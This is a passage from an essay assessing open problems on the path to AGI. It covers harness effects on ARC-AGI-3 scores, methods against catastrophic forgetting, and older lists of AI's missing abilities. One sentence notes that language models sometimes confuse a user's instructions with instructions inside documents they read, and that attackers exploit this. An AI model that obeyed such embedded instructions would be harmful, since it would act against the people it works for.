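| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At maximum effort the gap is 36 points, and with no extra reasoning it is more than 61. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so chance may explain some oddities, such as the model scoring higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

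The model also mattered a great deal. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the older model had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

### Which parts of a harness help

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested parts of a harness separately. A coding agent based on GPT-5.5, which could run programs and save its own notes, scored 24.0% on the public games. With an added log of every action and board, which it could search with code, the agent scored 41.2%.

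The log and the tools worked better together than either did alone. With the log but only the ability to read files, the agent scored 23.1%, about the same as with all the tools and no log. Letting it search the log for patterns raised the score to 27.2%, and letting it write Python programs raised it to 38.3%. Someone adding one part at a time might have tried the log, seen little benefit and dropped it.

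The agent's own notes were more like double Q-learning in Rainbow, because they were almost unnecessary once the agent had a complete log. Deleting the notes after every turn lowered the score by about four points for the agent without a log, but by only half a point for the agent with one, which is well within the margin of error.

The design was simple, with about 30 lines of instructions. A rival harness with about 600 lines of instructions and two helper agents scored 45.1% with the same model, but used 5.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process). With Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 model and a higher limit on actions, the simple design averaged 94.6%.

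### What the two scores imply

These results give some support to the view that the components of AGI already exist. Astra's weights were the same in both tests, and the features that nearly closed the gap were general features OpenAI already offered to its customers. Chollet, the test's designer, accepts such settings but rules out harnesses made specially for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Better record-keeping was much of the solution to learning over a long game, which someone who had tested the model only with the Standard harness might have listed as an unsolved problem.

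Similar gains appeared with other companies' models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an open harness with which Claude Opus 5 completed every level of 25 games. Its developers compare this with the model's official score of 30.16%, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the official score comes from hidden games and the 25 games appear to be the public ones.

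A harness can also be temporary. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best general ideas to move into the models themselves, as chain of thought did when OpenAI trained it into o1.

Those who consider integration unsolved can reply that people designed all of these harnesses. Some early designs worked only on games like those their designers had seen. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but its score stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down.

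That standard is reasonable for an AGI, but it makes the comparison with people less fair, because human testers kept their whole memory between moves. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would also play worse, so the Standard harness partly measures skill at taking notes.

The skeptics can draw a better argument from OpenAI's account. The company trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so Astra had already learned to work with the features in the Provider Adapter. The result suggests that training can fit a model to its harness, which would make integration easier for companies that control both. It does not show that engineers can join any two strong components afterwards.

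The games are also much simpler than most work because they have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. In NetHack, a dungeon game that can take more than 10,000 moves, Fox and colleagues found that their log nearly doubled GPT-5.6's average best score over five attempts, but only from 13.5% to 24.5%. Astra's best published game, with a simpler harness, scored 20.6%.

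In both Rainbow and the ARC-AGI-3 work, researchers found useful combinations without a new principle, but they had to discover the interactions by experiment, which was feasible because games provide a score quickly. Someone designing the memory of an agent that will run a laboratory for a year might have to wait a year to learn whether one change helped. Shorter trials would save time, but they can mislead. Distributional learning made no difference to Rainbow for the first 40 million frames, so a trial that stopped there would have missed its benefit.

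## Continual learning as a test case

An agent that runs a laboratory for a year should be better at the job at the end than at the beginning. People normally improve this way, and continual learning would let machines do the same. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the main difficulty of continual learning in 1989, so it is a good test of whether known methods can solve an old open problem.

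*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu et al., 2016) called the lack of suitable algorithms for continual learning "a key barrier" to AGI. Hassabis, a co-author, still considered the problem unsolved in 2026.

### Storing facts, recalling them and getting better

Suppose an AI agent starts work in an insurance company's claims office. A colleague tells it that claims above £5,000 need a second signature, and it stores the rule in a file. Three weeks later a claim for £6,200 arrives, and the agent has to find the rule and apply it. Recall can fail even when the rule was stored perfectly, for example if the agent searches for "approval" and the note uses the word "signature".

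After 500 claims, a good human clerk is better at the job. She notices that something is wrong with a claim before she can say what it is, and she copes with types of claim she has never seen. The essay *Continual Learning* reserves the term "continual learning" for this kind of improvement. On this view, a system learns continually only if experience changes how it handles new situations, so being able to read and write an external memory, as DeepMind's Neural Turing Machine could in 2014, is not enough by itself.

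An agent can gain a new ability from its notes without any change to its weights. For example, if it writes and saves a program that detects duplicate invoices, it can use that program next month. A fair test should therefore measure how well the agent handles cases that none of its notes describe, regardless of where it stores what it has learned.

### Why networks forget

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of an old skill when a network trains on a new one. Even a network with two weights can do it. Let its output be

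w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 1. Only w₁ affects the output, so training from zero gives w₁ = 1 and leaves w₂ at 0. In task B, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 3. The network outputs 1, which is 2 too low. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises each by 1, to w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The network now gets task B right, but its output for task A has changed from 1 to 2.

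The network could perform both tasks, because w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 solve them both. Alternating between the tasks during training would have found those values. Training on task B alone missed them because task B's error contains no information about task A. Large networks have far more capacity, but most of their weights serve many skills at once, so they also forget old tasks when trained only on new ones.

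Freezing both weights would prevent the forgetting, but then the network could never learn task B. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability, which preserves old skills, and plasticity, which allows new ones. The weights of a released language model are completely stable and have no plasticity.

### Replay, penalties and separate parameters

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training for new ones. It works well, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that the store has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Privacy rules may also require an insurer to delete old files. Developers who want to add a lot of new data often go further and train a new network on all the old and new data, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model.

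Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a penalty on changes to important weights, a method they named elastic weight consolidation (EWC). While the network learns task B, training minimises

L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢᴬ is its value after training on task A. Fᵢ, which comes from the Fisher information, estimates how much performance on task A would drop if that weight changed. The constant λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

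In the small example, w₂ had no effect on task A, so its F is zero and it can move freely. The spring holds w₁ at 1, w₂ rises to 2, and the network solves both tasks. If the springs were equally stiff, with F = 1 for both weights, λ = 4 and squared error as the loss, the network would settle on w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5 and get both tasks wrong.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed pattern for each task. Earlier methods had handled only about two patterns, while EWC learned a long sequence with a modest rise in errors. They then trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring human-level play as 1 point per game. The network learned several games with EWC, but without it the total stayed below 1 because the network never retained more than one game. The network with EWC also used replay within each game and had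 a few parameters specific to each game, so even this early success combined several methods. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work on digits in a paper with the same title as the original, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

Another option is to give each task its own parameters. A popular form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, one such adapter takes about as much memory as a short phone video, but adapters cannot handle large changes of skill. A system with a separate adapter for each task doesn't forget, provided it can identify which task it is doing. However, training one adapter doesn't improve the others, and using a single adapter for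 every task brings the forgetting back.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, and repeated this for thousands of pairs, one after another. Each pair had 1,200 training pictures and 200 test pictures. The pairs were equally hard on average, and the networks were scored only on the current pair, so neither harder tasks nor forgetting could explain a decline.

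On the early pairs, the networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th pair, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. In another experiment, a larger network learned to recognise 100 kinds of picture, adding five at a time while still training on the old ones. It ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. A simulated ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning, and its performance improved for about three million time steps and then collapsed, although the ground under it never changed.

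In these networks, many units had stopped responding and others had become nearly identical. A new network's random weights give it a variety of units to build on, but it loses that variety over long training. Dohare and colleagues restored it with continual backpropagation, which estimates how much each unit contributes to the next layer and occasionally resets one of the least useful. The reset unit gets random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero so that it does not disturb what the network already does. In a layer of 512 units, replacing one about every 200 updates was enough to prevent the loss of plasticity in the 100-picture experiment.

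Dohare and colleagues trace the idea of generating and testing units to Oliver Selfridge's 1959 program Pandemonium. An even more old-fashioned method, penalizing large weights, also kept the networks learning through at least 5,000 pairs. So known methods have solved this part of the problem, at least in small networks. Dohare and colleagues thought a systematic test on large language models would cost too much. In a cheaper experiment with digits, their larger networks lost less plasticity than the small ones, so the loss may be milder in leading models.

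Fixing both faults at once is harder because protecting old skills requires keeping some weights unchanged, while restoring plasticity requires resetting others. The 100-picture experiment avoided this conflict by keeping all the old pictures in training.

### Memories that change while the model runs

The most publicised recent methods come from Google. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a small neural network to a language model as its long-term memory. The weights of this memory go on changing while the model reads. As in attention, each piece of text produces a key k and a value v, and the memory learns to return v when it receives k. In the simplest case, where the memory is a single matrix W, the update is

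W ← W + θ (v − Wk) kᵀ

The bracket is the difference between the correct value and what the memory already returns, and θ sets the size of the correction. A large error, which Behrouz and colleagues treat as surprise, changes the memory a lot, and no error leaves it unchanged. Schmidhuber's 1991 fast-weight update is the same except that it has v in place of the bracket. The correction is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. Titans adds a deeper memory, gradual decay of old contents, and momentum, which helps the memory keep text that follows a surprising passage.

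The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and learned from 30 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. It averaged 52.5 on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 48.6 for a transformer of the same size. In texts of 16,000 tokens, one version found a hidden item at least 95% of the time, while several rival designs with a fixed-size memory mostly failed. These tests show good recall over one long input, but they do not show that a model becomes better at a job.

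Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, tested something closer to that. Google had released no code for Titans, so they rebuilt it, froze everything except the memory, and trained the memory on news articles. After 50 passes, the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place. They suspect that the frozen part keeps producing keys and values that no longer suit the changing memory, which would make this a problem of integration. But their models were very weak, all guessing fewer than 6% of the hidden words in the main language test, so the result is little evidence of how a larger version would perform.

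In November 2025 Google announced Nested Learning, which treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. The fast ones adapt to the current text, and the slower ones change only after the model has processed much more text. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, wrote that the approach could "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The technical paper, *Nested Learning* (2025), is more cautious. It describes forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network of limited size has to discard some information to make room for more. VentureBeat reported that Hope, a model built this way, did better than its rivals in initial tests of language, long inputs and continual learning. The central idea is again an old one, since in 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut gave every connection a fast weight and a slow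 weight, and used the fast weights to restore memories that later learning had blurred.

### Changing only a few weights

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model that has a large table of memory slots and reads only a few of them for each word. To teach the model a new fact, they updated only the slots that the fact activated unusually strongly compared with ordinary training text. Search engines have long used a similar calculation to find the words that distinguish one document from the rest.

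The team taught the model new facts and then retested it on an older set of questions. Its score on the older questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates, although it had learned the new facts equally well with all three methods. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding memory layers to existing models, again with little forgetting, though the balance between retaining old knowledge and learning new material varied with the task. In 1991, Robert French had already proposed reducing the overlap between the parts of a network that different memories use.

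This is the clearest quantitative progress on forgetting in language models, but it concerns facts. A new fact may need only a few slots, whereas learning to judge insurance claims probably changes much more of the network.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Several recent studies found that models forget less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives, so it may reach the new skill with a smaller change in behaviour.

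Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the tests were too easy. One study used data sets published two to seven years before the model, so the model may have seen them in its original training. Another used only jigsaw puzzles. Luo and colleagues assembled five newer visual tasks, including navigation, geometry and reading financial charts, and found that training models on them in sequence with reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting.

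They blame a mismatch in a common safeguard, which penalises a model for drifting from its earlier behaviour but measures the drift only on the new task. A model could pass that check and still change completely on an old task. Their remedy protects the m weights that moved most during earlier tasks:

L_RL + (λ/m) Σ |θᵢ − θᵢ′|

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, the sum covers only the protected weights, and θᵢ′ is a weight's value before the new task. This method is elastic weight consolidation with an estimate of importance that takes less compute to calculate. It reduced forgetting in models of three sizes. Reinforcement learning may still cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in many cases, but it does not solve the problem of forgetting by itself.

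### Written notes against changed weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) is the best direct comparison of notes and weight changes, and it covers eight methods. Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, leave the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly reviews the model's mistakes and rewrites its instructions, and ACE adds and removes entries in a written playbook. The other methods change weights or compress information into added components.

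In one test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after it rewrote the instructions for biology. Only a form of self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting level. This method trains the model on the new task while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version. Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem used much the same technique for image classifiers in 2016.

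The ranking changed when the task was to replace outdated facts. The test covered facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with facts that had not. Self-distillation lowered the score on unchanged facts from 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1, apparently because the model retained both old and new information. GEPA learned more of the changed facts than any other method but lowered the score on unchanged ones from 0.32 to 0.26. Of the methods that change weights, reinforcement learning gave the best balance, with an average gain of 1.6 points on the changed facts. Yet it did badly when the model had to predict share prices from company reports, where the reward was mostly noise.

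In the last test, which was the most like a job, agents carried out chains of dependent steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook raised the share of three-step chains that a model with 32 billion weights completed from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its score from zero to 40%. These results do not show which approach is better, because the models differed and the smaller one learned from another agent's experience. Both models did poorly on chains of ten steps.

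These results are evidence, but not strong evidence, against the claim that notes are always enough. Each time, both GEPA and ACE gave the model everything they had learned, whereas many agents search a large collection of notes for the few they need. A stronger model would probably also write and use notes better.

The table gives the scale of each approach and an earlier version of its main idea.

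| Approach | Scale of the tests | Earlier idea |
|---|---|---|
| Titans | Up to 760 million weights; single long inputs | Delta rule (1960), fast weights (1991) |
| Hope | Just over 1 billion weights; language, long inputs and task sequences | Fast and slow weights (1987) |
| Sparse memory updates | Just over 1 billion weights; new facts | Less overlap between memories (1991) |
| Protecting weights in reinforcement learning | Three model sizes; five visual tasks | Elastic weight consolidation (2016) |
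| Self-distillation | 8 billion weights; three subjects, changing facts and six years of company reports | Distillation against forgetting (2016) |
| Written playbook | 8 to 32 billion weights; the same tests and chains of up to ten actions | Case-based reasoning, which reuses records of past problems (1980s) |

The recent progress comes almost entirely from combining existing methods, so known methods are solving parts of the problem. They may already be good enough in a narrow setting. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual-learning methods on five years of data from the engineering company Bosch, during which 25 product configurations came into use. Cost-related measures were more than 40% lower than with the alternatives. But the task was always to predict when machines need maintenance. No test in the table covers months of varied work, and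 the method that did best at learning new subjects was among the worst at updating facts.

### Three views of what remains

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever about generalization, calls the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and does not expect a solution within a few years. *Continual Learning* goes further, arguing that nobody can forecast AGI while this ability shows no measurable progress. That complaint was reasonable for general tests of AI, but it is less so now that researchers can measure forgetting and transfer directly. However, there are only a few scores so far, all on small models, which is not enough to show a trend.

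A second view is that notes and long contexts make it unnecessary to solve continual learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects scaling whole systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims instead that language models would transform the world even without continual learning. That could be true even if AGI needs it.

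Long contexts alone will not be enough for a long job. Transformer puts the largest context windows at one to two million tokens. An agent that reads and writes 200,000 tokens a day would fill two million in ten working days. After that it has to summarise or search earlier material, and deciding what to keep is a skill that improves with experience. People who favour notes can answer that the agent can write down lessons about note-taking too, and that developers will train the next model on records of the last one's work. If new models arrive every few months, this training is a slow form of continual learning.

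Others expect known methods to work once companies apply them at scale. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that the problem may be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026, but none of the published work described here amounts to one. Companies may know more than they publish. They also have reasons to keep weights frozen even if they know how to update them safely, since users could teach a model to behave badly, and staff would have to keep retesting a model that changed every day. The lack of continual learning in products is therefore weak evidence that nobody can build it.

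### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could give copies of one strong model an unfamiliar office job for six months. The employer should be an invented company with its own products, rules and software, so that the model cannot rely on its original training. One group of agents would keep its weights fixed and use any notes, logs and search tools. A second would have the same tools and computing budget but would also update its weights every night by a published method. A third, with no memory from one day to the next, would show how hard the job is without learning. Newly hired people would provide the human standard.

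The protocol from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* supplies two useful measures. Suppose the agents learn one new kind of work in each of K periods, and let R(i, k) be the score on the kth kind after i periods, with R(0, k) the score on the first day. Then, averaging over the kinds of work,

backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k)

forward transfer = average of R(k−1, k) − R(0, k)

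If an agent scores 80% on invoices just after learning to handle them and 70% at the end, invoices contribute −10 points to backward transfer, and negative backward transfer is forgetting. If it would have scored 30% on complaints on its first day but scores 45% just before it starts handling them, complaints contribute +15 points to forward transfer. Forward transfer matters more here, because the agent cannot have notes on work it has not yet done. The researchers should also measure how long the agents take to learn a new procedure in the first month and in the sixth, to detect any loss of plasticity.

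If the agents with fixed weights matched the new employees on all of these measures, notes would be enough for work of this kind. If only the agents with changing weights did, the people who trust known methods would be right. The problem would still be unsolved if both groups fell well short, or if the weight updates helped at first and then damaged earlier skills. The researchers could take away every agent's notes for a day at the end to find out how much of its learning was stored in its weights.

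A poor harness or unlucky settings could spoil either group's results, so several teams should enter agents in each group and run many copies of each agent. A simulated office could run through the six months in days, but its customers would react only in ways its designers had thought of.

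## How open problems have been catalogued and how old lists have fared

Continual learning appears on many lists of what AI lacks, but the lists otherwise differ widely, partly because people start from different places, such as human psychology, a theory of ideal intelligence, the mistakes of current systems or the opinions of experts. Each starting point makes some problems easy to see and hides others. Enough time has passed since the older lists were written to check which of their problems needed new ideas.

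### Starting from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI by ten domains of human ability, each worth 10 points. The domains where AI systems score low form a list of open problems.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
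| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The totals depend on choices that psychology does not settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that testers still choose the weights, the conditions for the memory tests and the rule for combining the results. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the rule, because in a plain average a model's strength in mathematics makes up for having no lasting memory. It uses a generalised mean instead, where x is the score in each domain as a fraction of full marks:

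M = (average of x^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 57%. Lower values of p make the weak domains count for more. GPT-5 gets 49% with p = 1/2, and its score approaches zero as p does, because it scores zero in one domain. Averaging over a range of p values gives about 24%. That is probably a better guide than 57% to performance in most jobs, since a person with severe amnesia could not do them even if they were very good at algebra.

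The tasks that test long-term memory storage include recalling a grocery list, the name of someone met yesterday and a formatting rule discussed earlier in the week. An agent with a good file of notes might pass many of these tasks without getting better at a job through experience, so testers have to decide whether the file counts as long-term memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, used the same scores. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that closing the remaining gaps will mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, estimated a 50% chance that an AI system would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said newer models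 had made him more confident.

A list like this can miss abilities that people hardly differ in. Psychologists found the domains by looking at which test scores rise and fall together from one person to another, and an ability that nearly every adult has to the same degree doesn't show up in such data. For example, almost any office worker can distinguish their boss's instructions from instructions printed in a document they are reading. Language models sometimes confuse the two, which attackers exploit, but no domain in the table covers this ability. The list also leaves out six of the 16 broad abilities in the psychologists' fuller scheme, including touch and physical coordination.

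### Starting from theory

Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists 28 problems about AIXI (his definition of an ideal agent) and the prediction method behind it. Hutter ranked them by importance, difficulty and the time they would take, which makes the list unusually easy to check.

Hutter considered the grain of truth problem the most important and the third hardest. A player that reasons by updating probabilities can learn to predict an opponent only if it initially gave the opponent's real strategy some probability. Two copies of AIXI cannot do this, because neither can exactly model the other. Hutter thought a satisfactory solution would deserve a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award.

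*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) offered a solution seven years later. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the earlier paper did not state or prove the solution entirely correctly, and they supply a new version. Both papers rely on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that predicts what any program will do, even a program that consults the device. If a program consults the oracle about its own next action and then does the opposite, the oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random. The oracle lets players hold consistent beliefs about opponents who reason as they do. A real computer can approximate the oracle's answers but cannot determine how close its approximation is.

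The problem at the top of Hutter's list now has a claimed solution, but the solution has made little difference to practice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that agents based on reflective oracles still have major limitations. Meanwhile, engineers built programs that bluff at poker and negotiate in the board game Diplomacy without solving the general problem.

Hutter expected another problem to be among the five quickest to solve. Suppose every second digit in a string of zeros and ones copies the digit before it, and the rest follow no computable pattern. A child would soon predict the copied digits, but nobody knew whether the ideal predictor would. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) showed that its errors on those digits shrink towards zero. However, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, report that the proof depends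 on a result of which they could find no public version. They prove that for some patterns the total error grows without limit, though slowly, while the total of the squared errors stays finite. (Similarly, the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on grows without limit, but the sum of their squares stays below 1.65.) Their upper limit on the total of the squared errors grows exponentially with the complexity of the pattern, and 17 years after Hutter listed the problem, they still do not know whether that limit is close to the best possible.

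Nobody had to solve any of his 28 problems to build a language model. A list drawn from theory tends to leave out whatever makes intelligence feasible with limited computing, which includes most of what engineers have struggled with since, such as getting machines to learn to see or use language.

### Starting from failures or from expert opinion

Benchmarks list tasks that current systems fail. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, contains difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). When the test appeared in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. By November, Google was reporting 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

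This way of choosing questions exaggerates the gap. If a model can answer half of the hard questions experts write, and the organisers remove that half, it scores about zero on the rest, although it still knows half the material. The next model has slightly different gaps, so it scores much higher. Lists of failures also mix deep problems with quirks. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* mentions that leading models often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". This error occurs largely because models receive text in chunks of several letters, and it is weak evidence about general intelligence.

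Experts can filter out such quirks, but their lists are often too broad to check. *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* has ten items, which Manyika compiled for AI2050, a research programme he co-chairs, and last updated in June 2023. Most of the list concerns safety and society. The item closest to AGI is solving the scientific limitations of current AI. Its examples include generalization, causal reasoning and the ability to generate new knowledge, but not memory or continual learning.

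The list defines "solve" to include making "dramatic advances on" a problem, or making enough progress to stay ahead of it. Generalization is arguably already solved by that standard, since scores on the ARC puzzles have risen so much, but not in the ordinary sense of the word. This loose definition is reasonable for a programme that wants to fund many kinds of research, but nobody could use the list to work out how much is left to do.

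### Two old lists checked against the present

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues made claims that are much easier to test. They named several ingredients of human thought that the neural networks of the time mostly lacked, and set two challenges.

One was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's DQN program practised for 924 hours and scored less than 10% of what a professional player scored after about two hours of practice. An improved version reached 96%, again after a great deal of practice. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional within 20 minutes. Lake and colleagues added that a person can immediately adopt a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or narrowly beating a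 friend, while DQN would need retraining.

DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Frostbite in 2020, but with far more practice than any person gets. In 2021 the program EfficientZero beat the typical human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, though it remained far behind people on Frostbite. The best evidence of quick learning is now GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, where with the right harness it worked out unfamiliar games in about as few moves as a person. Those games change only when the player acts, so they do not test the fast reactions that Frostbite needs. A user can also give a language model a new goal in a sentence.

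Lake and colleagues argued that people learn games quickly because they never start from scratch. They were right about the gap between people and machines, but they left open whether the missing ingredients had to be built in or could be learned. Most of the progress since has come from learning, and pre-training gives a model a form of prior knowledge.

The other list is in *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. He discussed four breakthroughs that human-level AI would need. One was language with common sense, where he saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because a machine needs knowledge to understand what it reads but has to get most of that knowledge by reading. Pre-training largely removed this difficulty, because a network that learns to predict words gains a little knowledge and a little understanding at the same time, and each helps with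 the other. The transformer had been published two years before the book, so what Russell listed as a missing breakthrough mostly needed an existing method on a much larger scale.

The table shows a verdict for each item on both lists. The first eight items are from Lake and colleagues, and the last four are from Russell.

| Item | By December 2026 | Main method, and what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive physics | Partly met | Predicting hidden parts of videos. One model scored 98% on a 2025 test of spotting impossible events, but most models did no better than chance on a harder test that year |
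| Intuitive psychology | Partly met | Pre-training. GPT-5 got full marks on such questions from Hendrycks and colleagues, but small changes to the stories had misled earlier models |
| Causal models | Partly met | Pre-training. In 2023 GPT-4 judged which of two things causes the other with 97% accuracy, though it may have read the answers |
| Building new ideas from known parts | Partly met | Training on many small invented languages (2023), then reasoning models, which still make mistakes on long chains of rules |
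| Learning to learn | Partly met | Giving a large model examples in its prompt (2020). The lesson is lost when the conversation ends |
| Fast intuition to guide slow planning | Solved for board games | Training a network to predict the results of a search, as in AlphaGo Zero (2017) |
| Learning a written character from one example | Partly met | Several methods can recognise the character. Drawing it stroke by stroke and inventing similar ones proved harder |
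| Frostbite | Partly met | Reinforcement learning for the score, pre-trained models for quick learning. No one system has clearly done everything the challenge asks |
| Language and common sense | Solved for most purposes | Pre-training and scale |
| Building on earlier discoveries | Partly met | Pre-training on existing science. A model's own discoveries do not add up unless somebody saves them or trains on them |
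| Discovering useful high-level actions | Bypassed in software, open in robotics | Human language already has names for the actions |
| Deciding what to think about | Partly met | Reinforcement learning on long reasoning. Users often still choose how hard the model should think |

There has been some progress on all 12 problems, and nearly all of it used pre-training, reinforcement learning or both. This supports the view that known methods can achieve a lot on named problems. But "partly met" is a lenient category, because even when a problem is nine-tenths solved, the last tenth may need a new principle.

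### Bouchard's six problems in December 2026

Bouchard wrote in late 2025 that language models had made no progress on six problems. The table's scores for these problems cover all kinds of AI systems, not just language models.

| Problem | Verdict | Evidence of progress | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical planning | Bypassed in software, open in robotics | Agents complete software projects with many stages | Robots fail at most long household jobs |
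| Continual learning | Open | Newer methods lose much less old knowledge while learning new facts | No published test covers months of varied work |
| Learning from video | Partly met | A robot using Meta's video-trained model moved objects it had never seen | The model can plan only short tasks |
| Data efficiency | Partly met | GPT-6 Astra learned new games in about as few moves as people | It first trained on far more text than anyone could read |
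| Generalization | Partly met | The best score on ARC-AGI-2 reached 84.6% within a year | One harness raised a model's score to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another |
| Reliability | Partly met | In a 2025 study by Waymo, its cars had far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers | More than half of the four- to eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed human help |

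Bouchard could fairly object that some of this progress, in Waymo's cars and Meta's video model, did not come from language models. But the evidence for generalization and data efficiency did.

### What an entry needs

Someone else could accept the same facts and disagree with several of these verdicts, because the lists seldom specify what would count as a solution. A more useful catalogue would give six pieces of information about each problem.

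1. **A definition.** It should describe the ability without assuming a method.
2. **A failing example.** Frostbite was a good one because anyone could run it, whereas "causal reasoning" on the AI2050 list has no example at all.
3. **An acceptance test.** This is a result agreed in advance that would count as solving the problem.
4. **Known partial methods, with dates.** These show whether an old idea might work with more computing, as happened with convolutional networks.
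5. **Dependence on other problems.** Six entries that share a cause may need only one solution.
6. **The reason more scale would not suffice.** Had Russell written an entry for language, this line would have been the one to watch.

### Hierarchical planning as a worked entry

Planning in levels greatly reduces searching. A job with 12 steps and ten choices at each step has a trillion possible plans. If a planner first divides the job into four stages of three steps, it can choose among 10,000 outlines and then try 1,000 plans for each stage separately, for a total of 14,000 trials. The hard part is finding stages that barely affect one another, which the saving depends on.

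- **Definition.** The system pursues a distant goal by choosing stages, dividing them into smaller ones down to single actions, and revising only the stages that a change affects. It must be able to find useful stages for itself.
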